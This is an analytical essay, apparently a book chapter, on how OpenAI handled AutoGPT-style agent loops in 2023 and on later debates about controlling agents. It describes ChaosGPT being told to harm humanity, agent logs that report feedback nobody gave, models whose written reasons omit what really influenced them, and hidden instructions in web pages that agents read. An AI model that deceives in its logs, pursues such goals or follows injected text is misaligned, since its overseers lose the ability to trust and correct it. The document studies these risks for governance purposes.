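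Revoking an API key was OpenAI's most direct control, because it could stop one user's agent without affecting anyone else. OpenAI (2023) forbade customers to buy, sell or transfer API keys without its consent in its terms of use dated 14 March 2023, the day it released GPT-4. A hosted copy that asked visitors to paste in their own keys would have come close to breaking this rule. No revocations over AutoGPT were reported, but OpenAI would have notified customers by private email, so the lack of reports is only moderate evidence that there were none. Rohrer's case became public because he published the email.

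OpenAI's usage policies that spring banned a long list of activities, such as generating malware, fraud, political campaigning and anything with a high risk of physical or economic harm, but they had no rule about loops, unattended operation or the number of steps a program could take. An AutoGPT run broke the policies only if its goal or output did, and some runs probably broke them. OpenAI banned tailored financial advice unless a qualified person reviewed it. No qualified person was reviewing the agent that Corin asked for stock tips, but it is unclear whether the rule covered advice for the customer's own use.

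ChaosGPT was a much clearer case, because its tweet calling for people to be eliminated looks like a breach of the ban on violent content. On 5 April 2023, the day of the first video, SiliconANGLE (2023) quoted an OpenAI statement that offering its models through an API "allows us to monitor for and take action on misuse". Twitter later suspended ChaosGPT's account. It is not known whether OpenAI did anything about the user's API key.

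OpenAI monitored how people used its models, and in March 2022 it reported that it had stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3, some of them in ways it had not anticipated. But the monitoring was for harmful uses, and a program that spends all night failing to download an article about mutual funds is not harmful.

The rate limits were too high to affect a single agent. A limit of 40,000 tokens a minute allowed about six AutoGPT steps of 6,500 tokens each, and a typical run was slower. The limits could have slowed a hosted copy that ran GPT-4 on one key, since three visitors running two steps a minute each would have used up the allowance. These were the default limits for every customer, and OpenAI planned to raise them as it got more computing power. OpenAI also provided the spending limits that Richards recommended, but each customer chose the amount.

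On 13 June, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-3.5's input by 25% and the price of its embedding model by 75%, according to its *Function calling and other API updates* (2023). The price of fifty AutoGPT steps on GPT-3.5, each with 3,000 tokens in and 500 out, fell from 35 cents to about 28. OpenAI was still charging the launch price for GPT-4 in 2025, by which time o3-mini, a newer model, cost less than a twentieth as much per token of input.

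Finally, OpenAI could withdraw or replace a model. It had first promised to support the March version of GPT-4 only until 14 June 2023, but after customers complained it extended this to June 2024 at the earliest. Programs that specified plain `gpt-4` would switch to a new version on 27 June 2023 without any change to their code. OpenAI could therefore have changed how most people's agents behaved by training the new version to refuse open-ended goals from programs that ran it in a loop. Instead, it used the new version to make agents easier to build.

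### Plugins: the model developer's own tools

OpenAI had its own plans for letting models take actions. It announced ChatGPT plugins on 23 March 2023, a week after Richards created AutoGPT's repository and a week before most people heard of AutoGPT. With plugins, a user could ask ChatGPT to find a flight on Expedia, for example, or order groceries from Instacart.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) describes a cautious design in which the model could take "safe, constrained actions" when a user explicitly asked for them. Its web browser could fetch pages but not submit forms, so it could not make purchases. Another plugin ran Python code in a sealed environment with no internet access. OpenAI began with plugins from a dozen companies and admitted users and developers from a waitlist. Its testers had found that plugins without safeguards could send fraudulent emails, get around safety restrictions,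 or carry out instructions hidden in the text they read.

AutoGPT offered similar abilities without most of these precautions, and anyone could download it. OpenAI knew about such projects, because it wrote in its announcement that "many developers are experimenting" with similar ideas and linked to several of them. During the same few weeks, OpenAI was limiting access to tools in its own product while its API customers connected the same model to whatever they liked.

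Critics at the time were more worried about OpenAI's plugins. Dan Hendrycks, who had tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release, told the Financial Times (2023) that plugins risked a world in which humans were "out of the loop". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #1* argued that plugins gave future autonomous systems easy access to the real world, and that they had probably pushed Anthropic to connect its model to Zapier, a service that can act in more than 5,000 apps. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, so these aren't two independent opinions. The worry about competition has held up better than the focus on plugins, since AutoGPT's users did not need OpenAI's plugins to take people out of the loop.

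### What OpenAI's staff said about AutoGPT

Andrej Karpathy, whose tweet on 2 April 2023 sent many people to AutoGPT, had rejoined OpenAI that February. He called programs like AutoGPT the "next frontier of prompt engineering". In *State of GPT*, a talk at a Microsoft conference in May, he described AutoGPT as a source of inspiration but thought it did not work very well yet, and he advised against using it for practical applications.

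Lilian Weng, a senior researcher at OpenAI, took a similar view in *LLM Powered Autonomous Agents*, a post on her personal blog on 23 June. She described an agent as a language model with planning, memory and tools added, and named AutoGPT and BabyAGI among her "inspiring examples". She reproduced AutoGPT's prompt and observed that much of the program's code parsed the model's replies. The unsolved problems she listed included limited context, poor long-term planning and unreliable formatting, which users had been complaining about since April.

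Karpathy and Weng were speaking for themselves rather than announcing company policy. Their comments still show that people at OpenAI knew about the programs, so ignorance does not explain the company's inaction. By late June Weng, a senior researcher, had read the prompt closely, and neither she nor Karpathy treated the programs as a misuse of the API.

### Function calling

On 13 June, ten days before Weng's post, OpenAI dealt with the formatting problem by introducing function calling, which let a developer describe functions to the model, each with a name and the arguments it needed. OpenAI had trained new versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to recognise when a request needed one of these functions and to reply with the arguments in JSON. Given "Email Anya to see if she wants to get coffee next Friday" and a function for sending email, the model would fill in the recipient and the message.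 The developer's code then controlled whether the email was sent.

AutoGPT had been getting the same behaviour from an ordinary model by asking for JSON in the prompt and repairing malformed replies. Willison (2023), a programmer who writes about language models, recognised the new feature as the ReAct pattern, in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting, and noted that models were now trained to follow it. OpenAI had moved part of the scaffold into the model, so developers had less code to write and fewer errors to catch, though they still wrote the loop and decided what the functions could do.

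OpenAI also warned in the announcement that text from an untrusted tool could contain instructions that the model might follow. It advised developers to protect their applications by using only trusted tools and by asking users to confirm any action with real-world effects, such as "sending an email, posting online, or making a purchase".

AutoGPT's default of asking before every action was stricter than OpenAI's advice, but its continuous mode was laxer. In either mode, the program read any page its searches turned up, trusted or not. OpenAI worded the advice as something developers *can* do and did not make confirmation a condition of access. It could hardly have checked, because the code that asks the user runs on the developer's side.

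### Altman's answers to the Senate

On 22 June 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, sent written answers to senators who had questioned him at a hearing in May. Senator Durbin had asked what a law on liability for harm from AI should contain. Altman (2023) replied in *Questions for the Record* that AI services, the companies that build on them, and users should share responsibility for "the choices that they each control". He said courts should ask, for example, whether a developer had stated which uses it allowed and built reasonable safeguards, and whether a user had ignored the rules or worked around the safeguards.

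Altman did not mention agents, but his test is easy to apply to AutoGPT. Richards had built in an approval step and a warning about continuous mode, so a user who turned approval off would bear much of the blame for what followed. OpenAI controlled the model and access to it, but it would have had trouble showing that the user had ignored one of its rules, because it had no rule about running without approval.

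Altman's answer to the Senate fits volunteers less well. He wrote of "companies who build on AI services", but AutoGPT in June 2023 was a free program written by hundreds of contributors who had no contract with the people who ran it. Its README put all the risk on the user. OpenAI's own contracts were similar. Under its *Business terms* (2023), from that August, customers were "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs" and were to have people review them "as appropriate". These terms don't contradict Altman's answer, because a contract between two parties doesn't settle who should compensate a stranger. But they suggest that OpenAI wanted responsibility to fall on its customers when it wrote the terms itself.

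Altman also supported licensing future models more capable than any already shown to be safe. The companies that trained these models would need the licences, and might have to assess risks and adopt safeguards before release. Someone who wrote a loop around a licensed model would not need a licence.

### DevDay

OpenAI held its first developer conference, DevDay, in San Francisco on 6 November 2023. It announced GPTs, customised versions of ChatGPT that anyone could make without code and connect to other services. It also announced a context window of about 300 pages, much longer than the 6,000 words that had limited AutoGPT. In one demonstration, a GPT connected to Zapier checked an employee's calendar for conflicts and sent a message about one of them in Slack, an office chat program.

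The journalist Casey Newton asked Altman afterwards which actions OpenAI was comfortable letting GPT-4 take on the internet. Newton paraphrased the answer in Platformer's *How OpenAI is building a path toward AI agents*: "Clear, direct actions are OK; anything that involves high-level planning isn't." Altman added that the company wanted to keep things simple for now.

By then AutoGPT had been using GPT-4 for high-level planning for seven months, and OpenAI was still selling the calls.

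Altman was most likely talking about OpenAI's own products. His answer was accurate about ChatGPT and the new GPTs but wrong about what GPT-4 was doing on the internet that November. If OpenAI had meant it as a limit on its customers, it would have needed a rule, and it had none. Newton thought the dangers of agents would depend on how companies like OpenAI developed, tested and released their products. That view leaves out people like Richards, who was not part of OpenAI's testing or release plans.

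OpenAI later wrote explicit rules for agents, after it had begun selling its own. *Using Operator in line with our policies* forbids users of ChatGPT's agent to automate stock trading or to let the agent make decisions on matters such as credit, employment and housing without human involvement. OpenAI also brought back approval for some API customers. According to its *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026), "model-access intermediaries", presumably businesses that pass on access to its models, have needed its approval since 20 November 2026.

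### Practices for agents, and who was supposed to follow them

OpenAI's fullest treatment of the subject was *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, published by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues in December 2023. It proposes duties for each of the three parties involved in an agent: the model developer; the system deployer, which builds and operates the system around the model; and the user, who starts the agent and gives it a goal. It does not discuss AutoGPT or BabyAGI.

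Shavit and colleagues' main example is a user outside Japan who asks an agent to buy ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late for a refund. The developer could have trained a more reliable model, the deployer could have required approval for purchases, and the user could have declined to let an unreliable system spend money. Since each can blame the others, they wanted agreed practices, so that after an accident people could see who had failed to follow them.

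They proposed seven, and AutoGPT's record on them is mixed.

| Practice | Who would mainly carry it out | AutoGPT in spring 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Test whether the agent suits the task | Deployer or user | Left to users |
| Limit its actions and require approval for important ones | Deployer, but also developer and user | Approval on by default, but easy to turn off |
| Give it cautious defaults, such as asking when a goal is unclear | Developer and deployer | The prompt told the model not to seek the user's help |
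| Show the user its reasoning and actions | Deployer | Printed both at every step |
| Have a second AI system monitor it | Deployer or user | None; the model criticised its own plans |
| Make its actions traceable to a person | Not assigned to one party | OpenAI could trace a key to an account, but websites could not |
| Make sure someone can always shut it down | Deployer and developer | Ctrl+C, or OpenAI could cancel the key |

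Richards had anticipated several of these practices in a hobby project eight months earlier. Shavit and colleagues worried that people who must approve many actions quickly will become a "rubber stamp", a risk already present in AutoGPT, which let users approve a thousand actions at once. They also suggested that an agent should stop periodically until a person reauthorised it. AutoGPT's continuous mode did not do this by default.

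AutoGPT's deployer is harder to identify. Richards built the system, but each user ran it on their own computer with their own API key. Users therefore took on much of the deployer's job, including the duty to test the agent, probably without knowing it. Shavit and colleagues accepted that several parties can share a role, but left how to divide its duties for later work.

Shavit and colleagues defined a company that develops a model and offers it through an API as both the model developer and "one of the system deployers". That would make OpenAI also a deployer of every AutoGPT run that called GPT-4. Shavit and colleagues suggested that a deployer who could have halted an agent's serious, continuing harm, and did not, might bear some of the responsibility. This standard is more demanding than OpenAI's contracts, but they offered it as a basis for discussion and made no firm recommendations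 about liability. They also warned that the practices they described would not be enough even for the systems of 2023.

### What became of AutoGPT and BabyAGI

Richards and Nakajima changed their programs more than OpenAI ever asked them to, and in opposite directions.

AutoGPT's team, which raised $12 million from investors in October 2023, moved from the open-ended loop to the platform on which users build workflows from blocks. One of the project's example agents watches a YouTube channel for new videos. It transcribes each one, uses a model to pick out the best quotations, and writes and publishes a post about them. The model makes judgements inside some blocks, but the user decides in advance what the steps are and when the work is finished.

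This avoids most of the failures that Piltch and Corin ran into. The agent can't decide to search for the same article again, because the model does not choose the next step. But this design also gives up the original attraction, which was that a user could state a goal and let the program work out the rest. OpenAI didn't have to forbid that approach, because a company with customers needed its product to finish its tasks, and the model of the time was too unreliable to be trusted with planning the work.

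AutoGPT's original code is under the MIT licence, which lets anyone do almost anything with it, but the platform's code is under the Polyform Shield licence, which forbids using it to compete with the company. Richards had published AutoGPT partly so that no single corporation would control such software. He has narrowed that aim but not abandoned it, since the newer licence still lets people read, run and change the code. On the paid hosted service, his company can now close a customer's account and stop the agents in it, a power he never had over people who downloaded the program in 2023.

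Nakajima kept BabyAGI as an experiment. He published several successors during 2023, most of them named after animals in alphabetical order, and in September 2024 he moved the original to a separate archive. The BabyAGI repository now holds a different program, a framework for an agent that builds itself by writing and storing new functions. He warns that it is not meant for production use. Nakajima was trying to let the model write its own scaffold, whereas AutoGPT's team took planning away from the model.

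### Tolerance or neglect

OpenAI's conduct in 2023 can look like sensible restraint. The programs mostly failed, a typical evening's use cost less than a dollar, and there is no known case of serious harm. OpenAI also had some reason to expect this, because an outside safety group, the Alignment Research Center, had tested early versions of GPT-4 before its release. The group put the model in a simple loop that could run code and delegate work to copies of itself, and found it ineffective at copying itself and acquiring resources without human help. OpenAI published the result in the GPT-4 System Card, which Altman enclosed with his answers to the Senate. On this view, OpenAI knew its model was bad at acting alone, so it could let hobbyists find that out for themselves and could learn from what they built.

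A ban on loops would also have been hard to write, because many ordinary products call a model several times and feed one reply into the next prompt. OpenAI could have searched for AutoGPT's standard prompt text, as it had reportedly searched for "Samantha", but anyone could have quickly reworded it.

The less generous reading is that OpenAI could have done more. It had kept its models on its own servers, behind an API, so that it could intervene when people found uses it had not foreseen, and AutoGPT was such a use. It had ended Rohrer's access over a chatbot that could not take actions. It had restricted its own browser to fetching pages because it thought submitting forms was too risky, and then it sold the same model to people whose programs had no such restriction. OpenAI could have made confirmation before purchases and public posts a term of use, even if it could enforce the rule only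 after a complaint, but it gave advice instead.

OpenAI's tolerance is easier to defend for ordinary AutoGPT runs than for ChaosGPT. The ordinary runs did too little harm to justify cutting off tens of thousands of curious people, and OpenAI had evidence of the model's limits from the System Card before the craze began. ChaosGPT's user had posted the evidence in public, the existing policies probably covered it, and cancelling one key would have done OpenAI no harm. If OpenAI did leave that key active, it was relying on the model's incompetence rather than its own controls to prevent harm.

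The published documents do not show whether OpenAI's monitoring flagged AutoGPT's prompt, whether anyone at the company proposed a rule about loops, or whether it considered the revenue from millions of extra calls. They also do not show how far better monitoring, rather than competition for customers, led OpenAI to end pre-launch review in 2022. OpenAI's server logs and account records would answer some of these questions, but the company has not published them.

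## Arguments about what the wave meant for control

AutoGPT mostly failed, but people disagreed about what it meant for later models. Some concluded that developers could no longer decide whether their models became agents. Others thought the programs were good news for safety, and the writer Sarah Constantin doubted that they were agents in the sense that mattered.

### Can a developer keep its model from becoming an agent?

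One hope for safe AI was that developers would build very capable systems that only answered questions. In *On AutoGPT*, Mowshowitz imagined asking such a model how to build safe fusion power plants. It would give its best answer and stop, and people could use answers like this to work out how to build agents safely. The plan could work only if nobody wrapped code around the model to make it an agent, and AutoGPT's popularity convinced him that people would do that. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio made a similar point in *How Rogue AIs may Arise* in May 2023, writing that existing language models had "little or no agency" but that AutoGPT had shown how people could turn them into goal-driven systems.

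The argument runs as follows:

1. A language model is not an agent by itself, but a short program can make it part of one.
2. Many people have access to the model.
3. Agents promise money, convenience or amusement, so at least one of these people will write the program.
4. A developer that releases a model therefore cannot keep it from becoming an agent.

The arithmetic is hard on anyone who relies on restraint. Suppose 10,000 people have access to a model and each has an independent 0.1% chance of building a loop around it. The chance that nobody does is

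0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000045,

or about 0.005%. Persuading people to hold back helps surprisingly little. If a campaign cut each person's chance to a tenth of that, there would still be a 63% chance that someone went ahead. To get even odds that nobody did, each person's chance would have to fall to about one in 14,400.

These people's choices are not really independent, though. Nakajima got his idea from HustleGPT, and most later builders copied him or Richards. Everyone's choice also depends on how good the same model is. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the model is too weak for anyone to bother, and that otherwise each person has a 0.2% chance of building a loop. Each person's overall chance is still 0.1%, but the chance that nobody builds one is now about 50%. This may be why GPT-3 never set off a craze like AutoGPT's, although developers could use it too. Once a model is good enough that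 people want to build loops with it, copying makes restraint even less useful, because after one person publishes a loop, nobody else has to invent it.

A developer has much more influence over how many people have access to its model. If OpenAI had sold GPT-4 to only 100 vetted customers, each with the same independent 0.1% chance of building a loop, there would have been a 90% chance that none of them did. OpenAI would also have had to give up most of its business.

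The argument also shows only that somebody will probably build an agent, and an agent matters only if its model is capable and the builder keeps access to that model. Vicuna could not complete a single task in the same loop that GPT-4 used to win almost half its household games. A commenter on Seth Herd's *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape*, a LessWrong post from April 2023, illustrated the importance of access with a hypothetical case in which a future AutoGPT breaks into a supercomputer cluster, or tricks IT staff by email, and OpenAI stops it by banning it from the API. The agent might have obtained extra API keys, but every decision it made would still need a call to OpenAI's servers. An agent running on an open-weight model would have no such "stop button".

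OpenAI can stop an agent that uses its API by cancelling the agent's key, but only if it notices the agent and chooses to act. There is no public record that it cancelled even ChaosGPT's key. Another commenter thought it mattered little whether such programs used OpenAI's API or an open model, since people were trying every combination. The choice did matter in the spring of 2023, because open models performed much worse in a loop, but it matters less as they improve.

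OpenAI probably could not have trained GPT-4 to be useless in a loop without making it a worse product, because planning a house move for a customer takes much the same ability as planning the next action in a loop. Mowshowitz also doubted that Plan A was technically possible even without loops. A model learns to predict text written by people with goals, so it has to learn something about how people pursue them. He did not know whether training alone would make a future model act like an agent, and could believe "a wide variety of answers".

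### Weak agents now or strong agents later

Mowshowitz's Plan B was to have people build agents while the models were still weak. He thought nobody could stop people from building them eventually, so the only real choice was when. If everyone held back for years while models improved, the first person to add a loop would suddenly have a highly capable agent, a danger he called an "agent overhang". If people added loops to each model as it came out, agents would get stronger gradually, and some would fail in ways that alerted people to the danger while they could still correct their mistakes. He hoped for such "fire alarms", so he was glad that AutoGPT had arrived when it did.

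Rather than wait for accidents, he proposed, among other things, putting an AutoGPT-style agent into an online game with a goal such as collecting as much gold as possible, to see whether it tried to take over the game's world. The goal should not mention taking over, because the question was whether the agent would seek power as a means to something else. *Eve Online* would suit the test because players can pay for subscriptions with the game's own currency, so a successful agent could keep buying more accounts. He noted that the experiment would stop being safe if the agent became good enough at persuading human players to act for it outside the game.

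The weakest part of the case is the assumption that people will heed warnings. Mowshowitz knew this, and asked readers to name in advance an event that would make them worry. Without such an agreement, people can always decide afterwards that the alarm was not real. He took one candidate from the software entrepreneur Amjad Masad, who had called making money the ultimate test for an agent. A reader replied that it would depend on how the agent made the money. An agent that made money from small price differences between markets would be only a little alarming, but one that planted a false story in the press and profited from the resulting crash would be very alarming.

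Mowshowitz was pessimistic. He thought that safety testers examining a GPT-5-level model would most likely find things that everyone had previously agreed should prevent its release, and that the developer would then announce some safeguards and release it anyway. If he was right, early agents would reveal problems without prompting the corrections that were supposed to follow.

The reaction to AutoGPT was mixed in the same way. One commenter on Herd's post wrote that the program made them less worried about GPT-4 and its successors, because ChaosGPT was even worse at pursuing its goal than they had expected. People can evidently conclude from weak agents that agents are harmless. Another commenter was frightened that the program worked at all, since it was only some bad Python code wrapped around an API. A third wanted ChaosGPT's author prosecuted and disliked the joke of telling an AI to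 hurt people and laughing when it failed. Someone replied that politicians would do nothing until something bad had happened.

Another objection is that early agents speed up the development of later ones. AutoGPT attracted programmers and investors, and its users found out which parts needed fixing. Mowshowitz could answer that people would have made these improvements anyway, so making them early leaves fewer easy ones to add all at once to a stronger model. This is plausible, but it involves a trade-off. Suppose early tinkering brings dangerous agents a year closer, then slows later progress by six months because the easy improvements are used up. The trade-off is worthwhile only if the six months gained later, when people have stronger agents to study, are worth more than the twelve months lost.

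Experimenting with agent loops also doesn't prevent every sudden jump in capability. If the scaffold limits agents, years of practice with weak agents will use up most of the easy improvements. But if the model is the main limit, a much stronger model will produce a much stronger agent on the day it comes out, even if many people have been running loops on the old one. Those people would still have learned something about monitoring agents and protecting them from malicious web pages.

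Mowshowitz's short-term forecasts were more accurate than his argument required. He expected AutoGPT to stay severely limited and to prove "overhyped". He also predicted that the most successful agents would for a while be "less universal, less auto, and more bounded", which fairly describes the block-based platform that AutoGPT's team later built. He was apparently too pessimistic in predicting that by the end of 2023 someone would have released an agent that humans could not shut down. ChaosGPT, the obvious candidate, would have been easy to stop.

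### Herd's internet full of bots

Herd wrote *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape* in a hurry, and at the top he described himself as "suddenly unsure of everything in alignment" (the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend). The central one of his ten reasons for the title was that running a language model in a loop gives it several features of human thinking that it lacks on its own, such as control over its attention, reflection on its progress and a memory of what it has done. He accepted that AutoGPT and BabyAGI were limited and error-prone, but he inferred that they would be easy to improve because people had built them in days, with GPT-4 writing BabyAGI's code. He expected "an internet full of LLM-bots" within a year.

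The first agents were easy to build, but it was a mistake to infer that progress would be easy too. A loop is easy to write because the model does nearly all the work, and for the same reason a programmer can do little in the loop when the model keeps making mistakes. One of the commenters had already noticed this difficulty after several days with both programs. Even when writing blog posts from a list or chapters from an outline, the model drifted off task in a way it hadn't in ordinary chat. The commenter realised how much they had been helping in chat by giving hints and asking for rewrites. A later comment quoted Herd's forecast about the bots, followed by "Did this happen? At least not obviously."

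Herd returned to the question in a later comment, probably from around the end of 2024, judging by the models he names. He wrote that progress had been "a bit slower" than he expected, for two main reasons. First, models were worse at step-by-step reasoning than he had thought. People rarely write down all the steps of their thinking, so ordinary text contains too few examples to learn from, and developers had to train models such as OpenAI's o1 specifically to reason this way. Second, agents could not read web pages well. Language models should be able to read HTML, the code behind a web page, but real pages are messy, and agent builders spent their time working around the failures. Newer agents from Anthropic and Google DeepMind avoided this problem by looking at an image of the page. Herd added that the big companies had been more interested in improving models than in improving agents.

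This is one person's recollection, not a measurement, but it fits the case reports, in which AutoGPT repeatedly failed to handle web pages. It also gives most of the credit to model developers rather than hobbyists. Developers train models to reason and to understand images, and work on the loop could not have given the April 2023 version of GPT-4 either ability. Herd still expected agents built on language models to be the first dangerous AGIs.

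Herd's most hopeful claim in 2023 was that a person could oversee AutoGPT by reading its goals and the reasoning it wrote out, both of which were in English. He called this "incredibly easy interpretability", compared with trying to understand the billions of numbers inside a model. But he thought an agent could still misunderstand its goal or lose it among the subtasks, and he was appalled that someone had proposed "reducing suffering" as a top-level goal. As a commenter explained, an agent could reduce suffering by painlessly reducing the human population to zero.

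Other commenters doubted that the agents' English would stay readable, or that it contained the important part of their thinking. One suggested that agents might work more efficiently in a language of their own. Another wanted a way to measure how much of the useful thinking happened in the text and how much happened inside the model, where nobody could read it.

A simpler problem is that AutoGPT's readable logs can be false. Piltch's log described feedback on his tutorial that nobody had given. A log in English can help a reader spot a bad plan, but the reader needs other evidence to know whether the agent carried it out. The reader also has to be willing to stop the agent. ChaosGPT's user read its clearly stated goals and left it running.

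Herd thought that overseeing one agent well would not be enough, because anyone could start another. He believed defence was harder than attack, and concluded that the world would need very strong global monitoring, "including breaking all encryption". Commenters objected that this would break the internet too, and that encryption is itself a case where defenders have the advantage. One asked why OpenAI could not just monitor its own models while security firms dealt with the public ones. That would have been a far easier first step in 2023, when most of the agents were running on OpenAI's servers.

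### The case that language agents lower the risk

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini turned the point about English into a formal argument in 2023. They define a language agent as a language model plus files that record its beliefs, desires, plans and observations in ordinary language. They count AutoGPT, BabyAGI and Voyager as examples, but they mainly discuss Smallville, a simulated town whose residents run on GPT-3.5. One resident, Sam Moore, starts the day with the goal of running in a local election, makes a plan, and has everyone in town discussing his chances by evening.

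Their argument is that such agents avoid three well-known problems with AI systems that learn by trial and error from a numerical reward:

- The reward may not capture what the designers want. Researchers who wanted a system to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, and it learned to flip the brick over. With a language agent, they could have written "put the red Legos on top of the blue Legos".
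- The system may learn the wrong goal from a good reward. In one experiment, a system trained to open chests with keys learned to want keys, and went on collecting them when it had more than it could use. GPT-4 can work out that spare keys are no help once the chests are open.
- Nobody can easily tell why the system acts as it does. A language agent's goals and plans are in its files, so a person can read them, and a weaker AI could screen them automatically.

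To show how much this might matter, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini start from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of the chance that humanity loses control of AGI with catastrophic results. Carlsmith divided the question into a series of claims and gave each a probability, assuming that AGI exists and that the earlier claims are true. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reduce three of these probabilities, by large amounts in one version and modest amounts in the other.

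| Claim | Carlsmith | Large reductions | Modest reductions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe AGI is much harder to build than equally capable unsafe AGI | 40% | 4% | 20% |
| Some systems meet inputs that make them seek power | 65% | 32.5% | 49% |
| They gain enough power to disempower humanity for good | 40% | 4% | 20% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| All four together | about 10% | about 0.05% | about 1.9% |

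The results depend almost entirely on the meaning of a "very substantial" reduction. The large reading cuts the risk by a factor of 200 and the modest one by about five, while the summary gives a factor of roughly ten. The figures are intended only as illustrations.

The lower figure also requires great confidence that AGI will take this form. If language agents carried no risk and every other kind of AGI kept Carlsmith's 10%, an overall risk of 0.05% would require a 99.5% chance that AGI consists of language agents, and 1.9% would require about 81%. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expect language agents to prevail because they are capable, easy to use and easy to understand, but they concede that investment could shift to trial-and-error learning if it performs better. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* expected this shift. The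 commenter predicted that developers would train models on long tasks until the planning happened inside the model, leaving no simple chain of readable steps to inspect. The special training that Herd later described was a move in that direction.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also consider the worry that a future model, which they call GPT-10, might have its own goals and slip them into the agent's plans. They reply that nobody tells the model its outputs are driving an agent, so it has no reason to mislead. That may be true of some designs, but not of AutoGPT, one of their examples, because its prompt gave the model commands it could use to act. Their better reply is that the model's parameters do not change while the agent runs, so any long-term scheme would have to be stored in the agent's memory, where a person could find it.

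A further objection comes from experiments in which GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude explained their answers without mentioning what had influenced them, such as a user's hint that the answer was B. If a model's written reasons can omit the real cause, reading an agent's plans is less reassuring. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that agents would not receive biased prompts, and that GPT-4 did not make these mistakes when they tried it. The GPT-4 test is somewhat reassuring, but AutoGPT's prompts could still be biased, because it pasted in text from any web page it visited and many web pages are written to persuade.

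The biggest limit of their numbers is that, by their own choice, they cover only accidents in which people lose control of an AI, and leave out deliberate misuse. An agent that reliably follows plain-English instructions is safer when careful people use it, but it is also more useful to someone like ChaosGPT's author. One of Herd's readers had been imagining complicated ways for an AI to end up with the wrong goal, but after seeing ChaosGPT thought that "some idiot" would simply type one in.

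Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that it may be safest not to build agents at all, and they do not recommend making them more capable. They suggest that people who build agents anyway keep a model like GPT-4 and improve its memory and tools instead of training much stronger models. More of the progress would then come from the people who write scaffolds. This approach would work only if GPT-4 was already good enough at planning. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini believed it was, but AutoGPT's users had reason to doubt it.

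### Constantin's doubt that these were agents

Constantin agreed with the pessimists that a powerful, goal-driven AGI would threaten humanity and that people would probably be unable to stop it. In *Why I Am Not An AI Doomer*, also from April 2023, she argued that nothing like it was close. Her reasoning, as her essay's readers quoted and summarised it, was roughly this:

1. To pursue a goal in the dangerous sense, an AI must understand cause and effect, so that it can work out what its actions will lead to.
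2. It must also keep the same goal when its way of representing the world changes.
3. Language models can do neither of these things, and nobody knows how to build a machine that can.
4. So programs like AutoGPT are not the agents to worry about, and those agents will not arrive in the 2020s and probably not in the 2030s.

Constantin illustrated the condition about representations with a chess engine that has learned the game in one notation and cannot use its knowledge when the same game appears in another. A person who learns that money can be a number in a bank's computer as well as coins in a drawer still wants not to be robbed, but an AI whose goal was tied to the coins might have nothing left to pursue.

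One reader objected that it is easy to connect a chess engine to a vision system and have it play from pictures of the board. Another answered that this makes two AIs joined by some code, and that the engine has still not learned to read pictures. Both are right, and they disagree about whether to look for the agent in the model or in the whole system. Constantin's test is for a model's abilities. A third reader preferred to judge the whole system, since a single brain cell has no goals either. By that standard, a scaffold can supply something the model lacks, and AutoGPT did so crudely by pasting the user's goals into every prompt.

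Mowshowitz admired the essay but was not persuaded. He agreed that AutoGPT lacked a robust goal and thought this might be its fatal weakness. But he expected that "the whole internet tinkering at this for years" would produce a scaffold that could hold on to a goal about as well as people do. He also thought a model could not get much better at representing the world without learning about cause and effect. He disagreed most confidently with her view that there was too little money in solving these problems, since anyone who solved them would have a real agent to sell.

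In *Rethinking AI* (2024), Constantin no longer stood by her earlier essay as written. She had changed her mind about funding. She had assumed, for instance, that nobody would pay to train AI for robots, but one robotics company had since raised $675 million. She had focused on how lazy and conventional most people are, and had overlooked that a large enough prize selects for the few who are not. She now expected the industry to create real minds sooner or later, but she kept her doubt about agency. She thought there was something special about how people and other mammals pursue goals, though she admitted that she did not fully understand it, and she did not believe that any AI model of the time had it.

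That doubt was about the models of 2024, and later ones need a fresh look. It also matters less for control than it first appears, because a program with no will of its own can still send an email or delete a file when a user tells it to. Constantin's argument is a reason not to fear that AutoGPT would develop ambitions, but it doesn't rule out harm from the goals a user gives it.

### When a developer's safety tests go out of date

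Policy researchers had a more practical concern about the tests for dangerous abilities that developers run before deciding whether to release a model. After release, other people find ways to make the model do more, and the test results no longer describe what the public can do with it. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023) called these changes "post-deployment enhancements" and concluded that a single assessment before release is not enough. Its many contributors included several people at OpenAI, although being listed did not mean that a person or their employer agreed with all of it.

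The paper compares a model to a carpenter, whose abilities depend partly on the tools available. A table lists five ways to get more out of a released model:

- training it further on specialised data;
- asking it to reason step by step;
- giving it tools such as a search engine;
- using a model to search for better prompts;
- building it into a larger program.

AutoGPT combined three of these things: it used tools, asked the model for written reasoning and ran the model inside a program. But it appears in the table only as a reference number beside LangChain, the example given for larger programs. Elsewhere, Anderljung and colleagues cite AutoGPT to support the statement that developers are training some models to use a mouse and keyboard. The citation fits poorly, because AutoGPT trained no model and worked through typed commands.

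The paper stated that existing models did not yet seem to have abilities that posed severe risks to public safety. It gave no evidence, and did not claim, that AutoGPT made GPT-4 more dangerous. AutoGPT did poorly on GAIA, so it would have been a weak example in any case, but GPT-4's better scores there with plugins support the general point that tools can change what a model can do after its release.

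Testing a model in a loop before release, as the Alignment Research Center did with GPT-4, helps address the concern, but testers can try only the loops they think of, and thousands of users will think of others. Anderljung and colleagues therefore wanted developers to monitor what people were building on their APIs and to repeat a lighter version of the risk assessment regularly, for example every three months. If the tests were inconclusive because someone might later chain the model into a larger system, they wanted the developer to monitor it especially carefully for a period such as 12 months. If the risk proved higher than expected, they wanted the developer to tighten the restrictions or withdraw the model quickly.

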